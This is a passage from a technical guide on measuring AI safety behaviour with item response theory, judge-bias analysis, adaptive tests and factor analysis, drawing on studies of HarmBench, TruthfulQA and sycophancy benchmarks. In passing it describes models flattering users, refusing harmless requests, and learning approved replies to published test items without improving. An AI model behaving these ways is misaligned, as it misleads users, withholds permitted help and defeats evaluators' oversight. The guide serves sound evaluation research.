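Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per item at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. When they collected answers again, the scores still changed on a median of 2.8 per cent of items in the Do-Not-Answer benchmark and 25 per cent in TruthfulQA. Part of the difference came from the scoring, because the TruthfulQA scorer turns a similarity score into a pass or fail, and slightly different wording can change the result.

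If two runs disagree for 25 per cent of the models on an item that half the panel passes, about half the variance in the item's scores is noise. A true correlation of 0.40 with the total score would then appear as about 0.28. Averaging five answers per model would raise it to about 0.37. Collecting several answers at an ordinary temperature also helps detect occasional misbehaviour, since a model that flatters the poet in 30 per cent of conversations might look frank at temperature zero. Repeated answers make each model's scores more accurate but, as Takayama and Shimizu stress, they do not add respondents.

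For multiple-choice items, some models also output the probability they assign to each option, which carries more information than the chosen letter. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong scores. But mixing the two kinds of data is risky in practice. For 22 models with both kinds of MMLU record, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher trait levels, so part of an apparent difference between two models could come from scoring them differently.

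### How a judge's error can look like a trait

A program can score a multiple-choice item by comparing letters. A free-text reply needs a *judge*, which is usually another language model, and the judge's mistakes go into the response matrix together with the models' behaviour. Suppose the score of model $i$ on item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = t_{ij} + s_i + e_{ij}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the score a perfect judge would give, $s_i$ is the judge's consistent error for that model, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The random part weakens the correlations between columns. The consistent part strengthens them, because the same $s_i$ appears in every column. If $s_i$ is unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between any two items rises by the variance of $s_i$.

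For example, a judge might mistake hedging for honesty, and some models hedge more than others on every item. Suppose these differences in hedging account for 20 per cent of the variance in each item's scores, and the true scores on different items are uncorrelated. Every pair of items will then correlate at 0.20, and Cronbach's alpha for 40 items will be 40 × 0.20 / (1 + 39 × 0.20), or 0.91. The test will look highly reliable, but it consistently measures only hedging. A judge that was equally lenient to every model would do less damage here, because adding the same amount to every model's score on an item leaves the correlations unchanged.

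Something similar may have affected the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who scored each benchmark with the judge its creators prescribed. They explain the correlations among the eight benchmarks by three *factors*, dimensions inferred from those correlations. The four benchmarks scored by language models fall on one factor, which the researchers call refusal strictness. AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two scored by searching replies for set phrases, fall on the second. The other two, one scored by a classifier and one by a text-similarity program, fall on the third.

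The factors therefore match the type of judge exactly but the content less well. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, yet it falls under the same factor as the health benchmark that shares its scoring method. With only eight benchmarks this could be a coincidence, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs. Rescoring all the saved replies with one judge, and then with another, would help to settle the question.

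Repeated ratings from the same judge reduce random error but not the judge's consistent bias. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), four language models each rated every reply 100 times for perceived sycophancy. The average of those 400 ratings contains very little random error, but it guards against bias no better than four independent opinions would, and less well if the judges share a preference.

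### Checking the judge against people

People can check the judge directly by scoring a sample of the replies without seeing its verdicts or the models' names. At least two people should score each reply, because their disagreement shows how well the scoring rule works for careful readers. The sample should cover every model family, since an overall agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most.

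Suppose the sample has 40 replies from each of ten families, and the judge agrees with people on 360 of the 400. If the 40 errors are spread evenly across the families and in both directions, they are mostly noise. If 15 fall on each of two families, always in their favour, the judge has raised both families' pass rates by 37.5 percentage points. The agreement rate is 90 per cent in both cases. Forty replies per family are enough to detect an error that large, but detecting a five-point error would take several hundred per family.

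People may also be biased toward confident or polite replies. To check for this, the tester can rewrite a reply in a plainer style, keeping its claims the same, and see whether the score changes. Disagreement between people and model judges is an especially serious concern for sycophancy, where one study found such disagreement.

The tester should also count the replies that received no score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 169 models that answered all eight benchmarks, but they had to leave 35 out of their factor analysis because judge failures left some replies unscored. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab recommends methods that account for why data are missing. If a judge fails mostly on long or evasive replies, leaving out the affected models could remove the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

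### Publishing the answers

Most of these checks require each model's answer to each item, which developers and benchmark makers rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should release these answers by default, and supports this with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. In one example, 1,000 items were meant to test simple deduction about which animal fears which. When the items were grouped by the models' scores, they formed three clusters that matched the correct answers almost perfectly, with "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in the third. This suggests that the scores partly reflected which animals the models tended to name, which a single average would have hidden.

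The paper answers two objections. The first is that preparing the data takes work, but evaluators have already collected the answers, and shared formats reduce the remaining work. The second, more serious objection is that developers will train on published items. The paper replies that publication also helps developers filter known items out of their training data, and that embargoes, held-back items and access for verified researchers can limit the risk.

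That risk seems greater for safety tests, because a model could learn the approved reply to the poem item without becoming more frank in general. Publishing the scores and model names without the item texts would avoid most of this risk and still let outsiders recompute discrimination, leave out a developer or reweight the families. But checking the judge requires the items and the full replies, so a small group of trusted researchers would need access to both. They would also need the date and settings of each run, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model's behaviour had changed within two months under the same name.

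## Item response models: finding items that do not work

Once the panel has answered, the tester can first check each item by calculating the share of models that gave the keyed answer and the correlation between the models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. The tester should leave the item out of the second score because any item correlates with a total that contains it. In a test of five unrelated items with equal variances, each item would correlate with the total at $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45.

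*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives examples from MMLU of how widely questions vary in their correlation with the rest of the test. One question has a correlation of 0.84. Two others have correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

A good item can have a low correlation with overall scores, because the correlation also depends on how many models pass. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95 per cent of the panel passes an item, and the models that fail it are exactly the lowest scorers, the correlation is still only 0.47. Item response models avoid this problem by using one number for how hard an item is and another for how well it separates the models.

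### The two-parameter model

The *two-parameter logistic model*, or 2PL, gives the probability that model $i$ gives the keyed answer to item $j$:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's trait level and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a model gives the keyed answer half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the probability changes around that point. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

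The item about the bad poem is meant to measure frankness. If it has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, a frank model at $\theta = 1$ gives the keyed answer with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82 per cent, and a flattering model at $\theta = -1$ gives it 18 per cent of the time. With a discrimination of 0.3, the figures would be 57 and 43 per cent, so the item would barely tell the two models apart. With a discrimination of −0.8, the order would reverse, and the frank model would give the keyed answer 31 per cent of the time and the flattering model 69 per cent.

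A program looks for the trait levels, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed response matrix most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers usually set the average trait level to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The scale also has no natural direction, because reversing the sign of every trait level, difficulty and discrimination leaves every probability unchanged. A category whose keys are all reversed can therefore fit the model as well as it would with correct keys.

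The Rasch model simplifies this by giving every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor, for items that an AI model can pass by guessing, and the four-parameter model adds a ceiling, for items that even the best AI models sometimes fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four versions on their eight safety benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on every benchmark. The floor helped only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge gives even unsafe models some chance of passing, and the ceiling never helped. However, the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight benchmarks under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. A sample of about 170 AI models is large enough to show that discriminations differ, but too small to estimate each one precisely.

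### What a reversed item may mean

When an item has a negative discrimination, or a negative correlation with the rest of the test, the models that do better elsewhere do worse on it. This can happen for several reasons:

- The key is wrong, so the item rewards the answer it should penalise.
- The wording is ambiguous. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found an item in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench that asks, in heavy slang, for a scheming comic-book character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the item tests whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and did better.
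- The scoring is wrong. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same researchers found a grader that accepted 7 as a price in dollars but rejected 7.00, which penalised models for copying the question's own notation.
- The item measures a different trait. If the keyed answer to a question about a rare drug interaction is "I don't know", a model that really does know the answer will lose the point. When the more honest models on the panel also know more medicine, the item will look reversed.
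- The item is sound, but its wrong answer is tempting. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found six apparently reversed items among 165 expert-written science questions whose keys they took to be correct. Weaker models seemed to guess almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same plausible mistake.

The response matrix looks much the same in all these cases, so someone has to read the item and sometimes the models' replies.

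Statistical software can also hide reversed items if it allows only positive discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imposed this restriction by using a log-normal prior, as did Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. An item with a wrong key then gets a discrimination close to zero and looks merely uninformative. This does little harm when the goal is to shorten an established benchmark, but a tester looking for wrong keys should compute the item-rest correlations first or use software that allows negative values.

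The search also depends on most of the keys being right. In *β³-IRT* (2019), where the respondents were classifiers (programs that sort data into categories), most items with negative discriminations had wrong labels, and none appeared when all the labels were correct, but the method needs data with very few wrong labels. If more than half of an item pool's keys are wrong, better respondents tend to get lower total scores, and the correctly keyed items look reversed.

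### Why sound items should not correlate negatively

Truong and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for treating a negative correlation as suspicious in AI benchmarks. It assumes that a single trait drives the answers to every item, that a higher trait level never lowers the chance of giving the keyed answer, and that, among models with the same trait level, passing one item is unrelated to passing another.

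Pick two models at random, with trait levels $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and compare their chances of passing items $j$ and $k$. Whichever model has more of the trait has at least as good a chance on both items. The two differences therefore never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative:

$$\big(p_j(\theta)-p_j(\theta')\big)\big(p_k(\theta)-p_k(\theta')\big) \ge 0$$

The average of this product over all pairs of models is twice the covariance between the two chances, so that covariance can't be negative. By the third assumption, the randomness in the individual answers adds nothing to it, so the answers can't have a negative covariance either. The rest-of-test score is the sum of the other items, so its covariance with item $j$ is the sum of their covariances with item $j$, which can't be negative.

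For example, if half the panel is at $\theta = 1$ and half at $\theta = -1$, two items like the working poem item correlate at 0.40. One of those items and the item with a discrimination of −0.8 correlate at −0.24.

Truong and colleagues start from a stronger assumption, that a model's average score contains all the information the test gives about its trait level. This assumption leads to the Rasch model, which doesn't fit safety items well. The argument above works for any item response curves that never fall, so it doesn't need the Rasch model.

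The rule fails when a pool measures more than one trait and the traits are negatively correlated. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, trait levels on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with trait levels on HarmBench and another benchmark of harmful requests. If a tester pooled a few hundred harmful-request items with a few dozen harmless-request items, many sound items in the smaller group would look reversed.

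A sycophancy test has the same problem with its control items, in which the user is right. A model that contradicts everybody passes the items where the user is wrong and fails the controls. If the panel includes many such models, the controls may correlate negatively with the rest of the test, and a tester might delete them even though they are there to catch those models. The tester should compute the correlations separately for the controls.

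Item-rest correlations can miss faults that items share. If the writing model makes the same mistake in 30 items built from one template, those items will correlate positively with each other, which raises their item-rest correlations. Near-duplicates also violate the third assumption, because two items about the same poem share more than the trait. Non-negative correlations don't prove that the items measure only one trait, or that it is the right one, as the antibiotics question showed.

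### How many sound items look bad by chance

With a small panel, a sound item can have a negative correlation simply by bad luck. If the true correlation is $\rho$, the chance of observing a negative one with $n$ independent models is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n-3}\;\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true correlation of 0.2, this is 3.8 per cent with 80 models and 17 per cent with 25. In a pool of 5,000 sound items of this kind, about 190 would look reversed with 80 models and about 850 with 25. The panel of 80 related models in the previous section was worth about 29 independent ones for estimating a correlation, and would wrongly flag about 750.

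If we add 100 items that really are reversed, with a true correlation of −0.2, about 96 of them will show a negative correlation in a panel of 80 independent models. Roughly a third of all the flagged items will then be truly reversed. With 25 models, fewer than one in ten flagged items will be truly reversed.

Starting with the items that have the most negative correlations is much better than reading every item below zero. With 80 independent models and a cut-off of −0.2, the tester would flag about half of the 100 bad items and only about one sound item. With 25 models, the same cut-off would flag more than 140 sound items.

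Land and Bikel's results are consistent with this. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, in most of which a model has to choose the best of two or more replies. They fit the four-parameter model to each item twice. In one fit, the chance of giving the keyed answer rises towards certainty as models get stronger, and in the other it falls towards zero. They then rank items by how much better the falling curve explains the answers than the rising one.

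Of the 200 items that the new method ranked as most suspicious, 95 per cent had wrong labels, excluding items with no single best answer. Ranking by item-rest correlation gave 88 per cent, and ranking by 2PL discrimination gave 72.5 per cent. But among the first 100 items, the new method and item-rest correlation both reached 98 per cent, so a tester with time to read only 100 items may not need the more complicated model. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, so these percentages could be too high if it makes the same mistakes as the models on the panel.

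Halving the panel to 57 models barely changed the result for the first 100 items. The share of these items with wrong labels fell to 90 per cent with 29 models and 85 per cent with 15. The decline is smaller than the calculation above might suggest, partly because the first 100 are extreme cases from a very large pool, and partly because the smaller panels kept the full range from weak to strong models. A safety panel whose models all behave similarly would probably do worse.

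Different statistics also catch different items. Truong and colleagues tried three correlation-based measures on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. None of the measures found all 88, and each flagged a different set. Counting a question as suspicious if any measure flagged it eventually found more of the invalid questions, while counting only those flagged by all three gave a shorter list with a higher share of invalid ones. When experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, they confirmed problems in up to 84 per cent of them.

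### Item information and the choice of good items

The 2PL can also be used to choose the best items for a shorter test. The *information* in an item at trait level $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

An item's information is highest when $\theta$ equals the item's difficulty, where $P$ is one half. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 has an information of 0.5625, nine times the 0.0625 of an item with a discrimination of 0.5. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of a model's trait level is roughly one over the square root of the total. Ten of the stronger items at the right difficulty give a standard error of 0.42, as do 90 of the weaker ones.

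The stronger item has this advantage only for models whose ability is near its difficulty. For a model three units away, the stronger item's information is 0.024 and the weaker item's is 0.037, because the model is almost certain to pass or fail the stronger item and the tester learns little from the result. The formula also squares the discrimination, so a strongly reversed item gets the same information as an equally strong sound one. The tester therefore has to remove bad items before choosing by information.

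Estimated discriminations can also be misleading. If an item happens to split the panel perfectly, with every model above some trait level passing and every model below it failing, a steeper curve always fits better and the estimate grows without limit. Such a split is more likely to occur by chance when the panel is small. The priors used in regularised fitting keep the estimate finite. In the split-panel check described in the previous section, they also raised the share of discrimination that the top 25 HarmBench items kept in the other half of the panel from 38 to 76 per cent, with a similar gain on AdvBench.

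The improvement is welcome, but part of it is automatic. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would raise the figure to 100 per cent without improving the choice of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly reduced the extreme values. A tester could also check whether the items rank in the same order in both halves. Even with priors, about a quarter to a third of the best items' apparent discrimination disappeared in the second half.

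### Short tests and what they leave out

An *adaptive test* uses item information to choose items one at a time. It starts from an average trait level, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks. They estimated the item properties on some models, then checked how closely a short test's ranking of ten other models matched the full benchmark's. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits, aiming for a rank correlation of 0.90.

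| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in the adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

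The savings are large on some benchmarks, but random items did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 were enough. One likely reason is that only 29 models answered SafetyBench, which left 19 for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 items, so many of the highest discrimination estimates were probably due to chance.

Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short tests, which give every model the same items. These are easier to reuse, and on AIR-Bench they needed only slightly more items than the adaptive test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive and random item selection on eight benchmarks. With ten items, adaptive selection reproduced the scores on three of them with 18 to 34 per cent less error, but with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

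Choosing items this way can narrow what the test covers. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, and a six-item test can cover at most six of them. A model could become much more dangerous in any of the others without its score changing. Smaller pools can have the same problem. If half of the sycophancy items concern false claims, those items dominate the total score and therefore correlate with it best. The 48 most discriminating items might then include 40 about false claims and none about reckless plans. To prevent this, the tester can choose the most informative items within each facet instead of across the whole pool.

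Testers also lose items before fitting the model, because they usually drop any item to which the whole panel gives the same answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues went from 5,255 items to 5,067 after removing these and unanswered ones. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8 per cent of their pool, because every generative model gave the same answer. A large share of these were safety items, including 185 of the 583 items in the safety part of one benchmark, nearly a third.

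Items that every model passes or every model fails can't rank the current models, but they may matter most. If all 80 models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, the item contributes nothing to the scale, yet the first model that does explain it is far more alarming than one that praises a few more bad poems. A unanimous pass also doesn't mean that failures are very rare. If one model in a hundred would fail an item, a panel of 80 independent models has a 45 per cent chance of containing no failures. And if every model praises a bad poem, the tester has found a universal fault that a trait score can't show. It makes sense to keep such items on a separate list, give them to every new model, and report each failure individually.

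Nearly unanimous items cause a milder version of the problem. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies more than 95 per cent of the time, and the 2PL spread those models over trait levels from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this as extra resolution, since models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart. But the logistic scale stretches differences near 100 per cent, so converting those two scores to log-odds is enough to put them 3.8 units apart. The difference between 43 unsafe replies per 1,000 items and one may be important, but it was already visible in the original scores.

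A successful short test shows only that the full test is redundant, though it is easy to mistake this for evidence that the full test is valid. A benchmark made of 5,000 copies of the antibiotics question could be reproduced perfectly from one item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

When they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (the other benchmark of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores rose with refusal, the correlation increased to 0.96, the highest of the seven combinations they tried. But the reversed version rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

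The biology part of WMDP has a similar problem. It asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and counts a correct answer as unsafe. On this benchmark, the trait that Spagliardi and colleagues call safety ability is therefore largely ignorance of biology. Seventy-eight items reproduce the ranking of models well, but a model may rank as safe only because it is weak.

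### Traits with a best middle level

The 2PL assumes that a higher trait level never makes a model less likely to give the keyed answer. This is reasonable for arithmetic but not for caution. A model with too little caution helps a user make a nerve agent, and one with too much won't tell a user how much bleach to put in the laundry. If models at both extremes fail an item, the probability of the keyed answer should rise and then fall as caution increases.

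Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for such items. In place of a single difficulty, each item has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the probability of success is

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

The first curve rises as the model passes the lower limit, and the second falls as it passes the upper one. The constant $A$ makes the probability exactly 1 at the midpoint. The slope $a'$ equals $a + e^{1/r} - 1$, where $r$ is half the distance between the limits, so narrow bands have steeper sides, which keeps the probability close to one half at each limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the ordinary 2PL. Psychologists have long used related "unfolding" models to measure attitudes.

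One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The middle option has the highest average payout, at 15 dollars. A very risk-averse model takes the certain 10 dollars, and a reckless one takes the 1 per cent chance of 500. With limits of −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion, and $a = 1$, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100 per cent chance of success, a model at 1 about 54 per cent, and a model at 2 about 17 per cent.

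If a tester fitted the 2PL to this item, the result would depend on which models were on the panel. The item would look sound in a panel of models between −3 and −1, where success rises with risk aversion, but reversed in a panel between −1 and 1, where success falls. In a panel spread evenly from −3 to 1, success is uncorrelated with risk aversion, and the tester might discard a good item.

To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 easy multiple-choice items for each of four tendencies, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 set each item's limits using a written rubric. Twelve language models then answered the items under instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other, in steps from −3 to 3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured level followed the instructions closely, with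 correlations of 0.9 or more. Exceptions included a model whose measured introversion barely followed the instructions.

Measuring the models' tendencies only slightly improved predictions of their behaviour on other tests. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, the researchers trained a program to predict which ones each model would get right. They scored the program by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three of the tendencies raised the score by 0.019 for benchmarks the program hadn't seen in training, and by almost nothing for those it had. These comparisons test whether tendencies improve predictions based on capabilities, but not whether a two-sided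 curve predicts better than an ordinary one.

Because the limits come from the text, only each model's own level has to be estimated, and that doesn't take a panel of other models. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to a general set of tendencies, with rubrics and machine-written items for each. However, a wrong limit does the same damage as a wrong key, and the tester no longer has a panel's answers to help detect it. The tester could restore some of the check by collecting those answers anyway and looking for items that models fail inside the supposed band or pass well outside it.

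More simply, the tester can keep the 2PL by splitting the trait into two scales on which more is better, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and fitting each separately. A model that refuses everything then scores high on the first scale and very low on the second.

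## Factor analysis: how many things the items measure

Splitting caution into two scales, one for refusing harmful requests and one for answering harmless ones, is worthwhile only if models can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers usually test this with *factor analysis*, which uses the correlations among items or tests to look for a small number of factors that could have produced them.

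### From a correlation table to factors

Suppose 80 models take four short tests, and their scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Weapons | Fraud | False claims | Bad poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapons requests | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Refusing fraud requests | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Correcting false claims | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Frankness about bad poems | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

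If a single factor produced the correlations in the table, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test is related to the factor. No set of four loadings reproduces the table. The closest fit gives every test a loading of 0.65 and predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair, which is too low for the similar tests and too high for the others.

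Two factors fit exactly. The refusal tests load 0.8 on one factor, the other two tests load 0.8 on a second, and the factors correlate at 0.5. Tests of the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different factors at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In general, the predicted correlation table is

$$R = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, $\Phi$ the correlations among the factors, and $\Psi$ the variance that belongs to each test alone.

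The table fits equally well with a model in which all four tests load 0.57 on one general factor and each pair of similar tests also loads 0.57 on its own smaller factor, uncorrelated with the other factors. Similar tests share both factors, so their correlation is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. The other pairs share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.32. One researcher can therefore report two traits while another reports general safety with two specialities (a *bifactor* structure), and there is no way to tell from the table which is right.

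*Exploratory* factor analysis lets every test load on every factor, and the researcher names the factors after seeing the loadings. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor, then checks how well that plan reproduces the correlations. If a machine-written pool has facet quotas, they already provide such a plan.

*Multidimensional item response theory* (MIRT) does the same job with single items. It extends the 2PL by giving each model several trait levels:

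$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} + d_j\Big)$$

Here $a_{jk}$ is how strongly item $j$ depends on trait $k$, and $d_j$ sets how easy the item is. Suppose the antibiotics question has a slope of 0.5 on honesty and 1.5 on medical knowledge, with $d_j = 0$. An honest model that knows little medicine, with honesty at 1 and knowledge at −1, passes with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27 per cent. A dishonest model that knows a lot, with those values reversed, passes 73 per cent of the time. MIRT can detect the item's dependence on knowledge only if the pool has other items on each trait and the panel includes models that are high on one trait and low on the other.

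### Choosing the number of factors

Adding a factor brings the predicted correlations closer to the observed ones even when the factor is only noise, so testers need a rule for when to stop. *Parallel analysis* divides the variance of all the tests into successive components, each accounting for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and keeps those larger than the matching components in random data.

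The common version of this rule can miss real factors. In the toy table, the first component is worth 2.28 tests and the second exactly 1.00. With 80 models and four unrelated tests, the second component is usually a little above 1 by chance, so the rule would keep only one factor, although two equally strong factors generated the table.

Fit indices measure how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Two common ones are

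$$\mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{df\,(n-1)}}, \qquad \mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

If the factors are right, the total discrepancy $\chi^2$ should be close to $df$, the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the program can adjust. The number of models is $n$, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline in which no tests correlate. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 or a CFI above 0.95 counts as a good fit.

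A third approach is to hide some answers, fit the factors to the rest, and check how well the fitted model predicts the hidden ones. The usual score is *log-loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

A factor structure can fit the data well but predict held-out answers poorly. *AI Cartography* compared six structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models to six capability benchmarks. The most flexible one, with a general factor and six correlated specific factors, fit best, with an RMSEA of 0.04. But its predictions ranked a random held-out success above a random held-out failure only 77 per cent of the time. Removing the correlations among the specific factors raised this to 95 per cent, while the RMSEA rose only to 0.05. Six unrelated factors with no general factor also reached 95 per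 cent, so held-out prediction can rule out a bad structure without identifying a single right one.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who tested 192 models, estimated a separate trait level for each of their eight safety benchmarks and then factor-analysed the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in those trait levels, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They chose three:

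| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 0.89 (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, loads on the opposite end of the refusal factor, consistent with the negative correlations in the previous section. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01), while contextual harm and refusal strictness correlate at 0.65.

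The evidence against a single factor is strong. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the usual limit. The choice between two and three factors is much less certain. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, but the RMSEA stayed above the usual limit in both cases. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. The high CFI with three factors isn't very surprising, because an exploratory three-factor model has 21 adjustable parameters to fit only 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks.

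Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then fitted MIRT directly to the 134 models' answers to 5,055 items and tested it on models left out of the fitting. Their figures work out to a log-loss per answer of 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion, which seems right.

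The factor names are less certain than the number of factors. In an informal account, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they "eyeballed carefully" the loadings behind the names. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench, a list of plain harmful requests, falls under contextual harm. The factors also match the kinds of judge, as an earlier section described, so "judged by a language model" describes the first factor as accurately as "refusal strictness" does.

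The analysis also doesn't separate machine-written items from human-written ones. Language models wrote most of the items in at least three of the benchmarks (AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and OR-Bench-Hard), while people wrote TruthfulQA. The three machine-written benchmarks fall under three different factors, which is some evidence that machine authorship alone doesn't create a dominant factor. But different models wrote them with different instructions, so a quirk of one writing model could still affect all the items in its benchmark.

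### Several dimensions inside HarmBench

A single benchmark can also mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items in three of its four relevant datasets, which left too little variation to be useful. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67 per cent, which left enough variation to analyse 81 models and 398 items. Two language models judged each reply, which passed only if both gave it full marks.

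HarmBench has 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several models to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. Always predicting a 67 per cent chance of passing would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

| Fitted model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 |
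| One dimension, equal discriminations (Rasch) | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a floor for guessing (3PL) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten exploratory dimensions | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three named dimensions (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 |
| Seven named dimensions (kinds of harm) | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 is misleading because the fitting program probably failed to find a good one-dimensional 2PL, which inflated the first figure. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL must match the training answers at least as well. Judging by the published statistics, this one matched them much worse. The fair comparison is with 0.322, which Stewart and colleagues also use. Against that figure, the three named dimensions raise the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 72 to 77 per cent. They predicted better in all five splits, and forcing equal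 discriminations in both models gave a similar gain, from 0.330 to 0.263.

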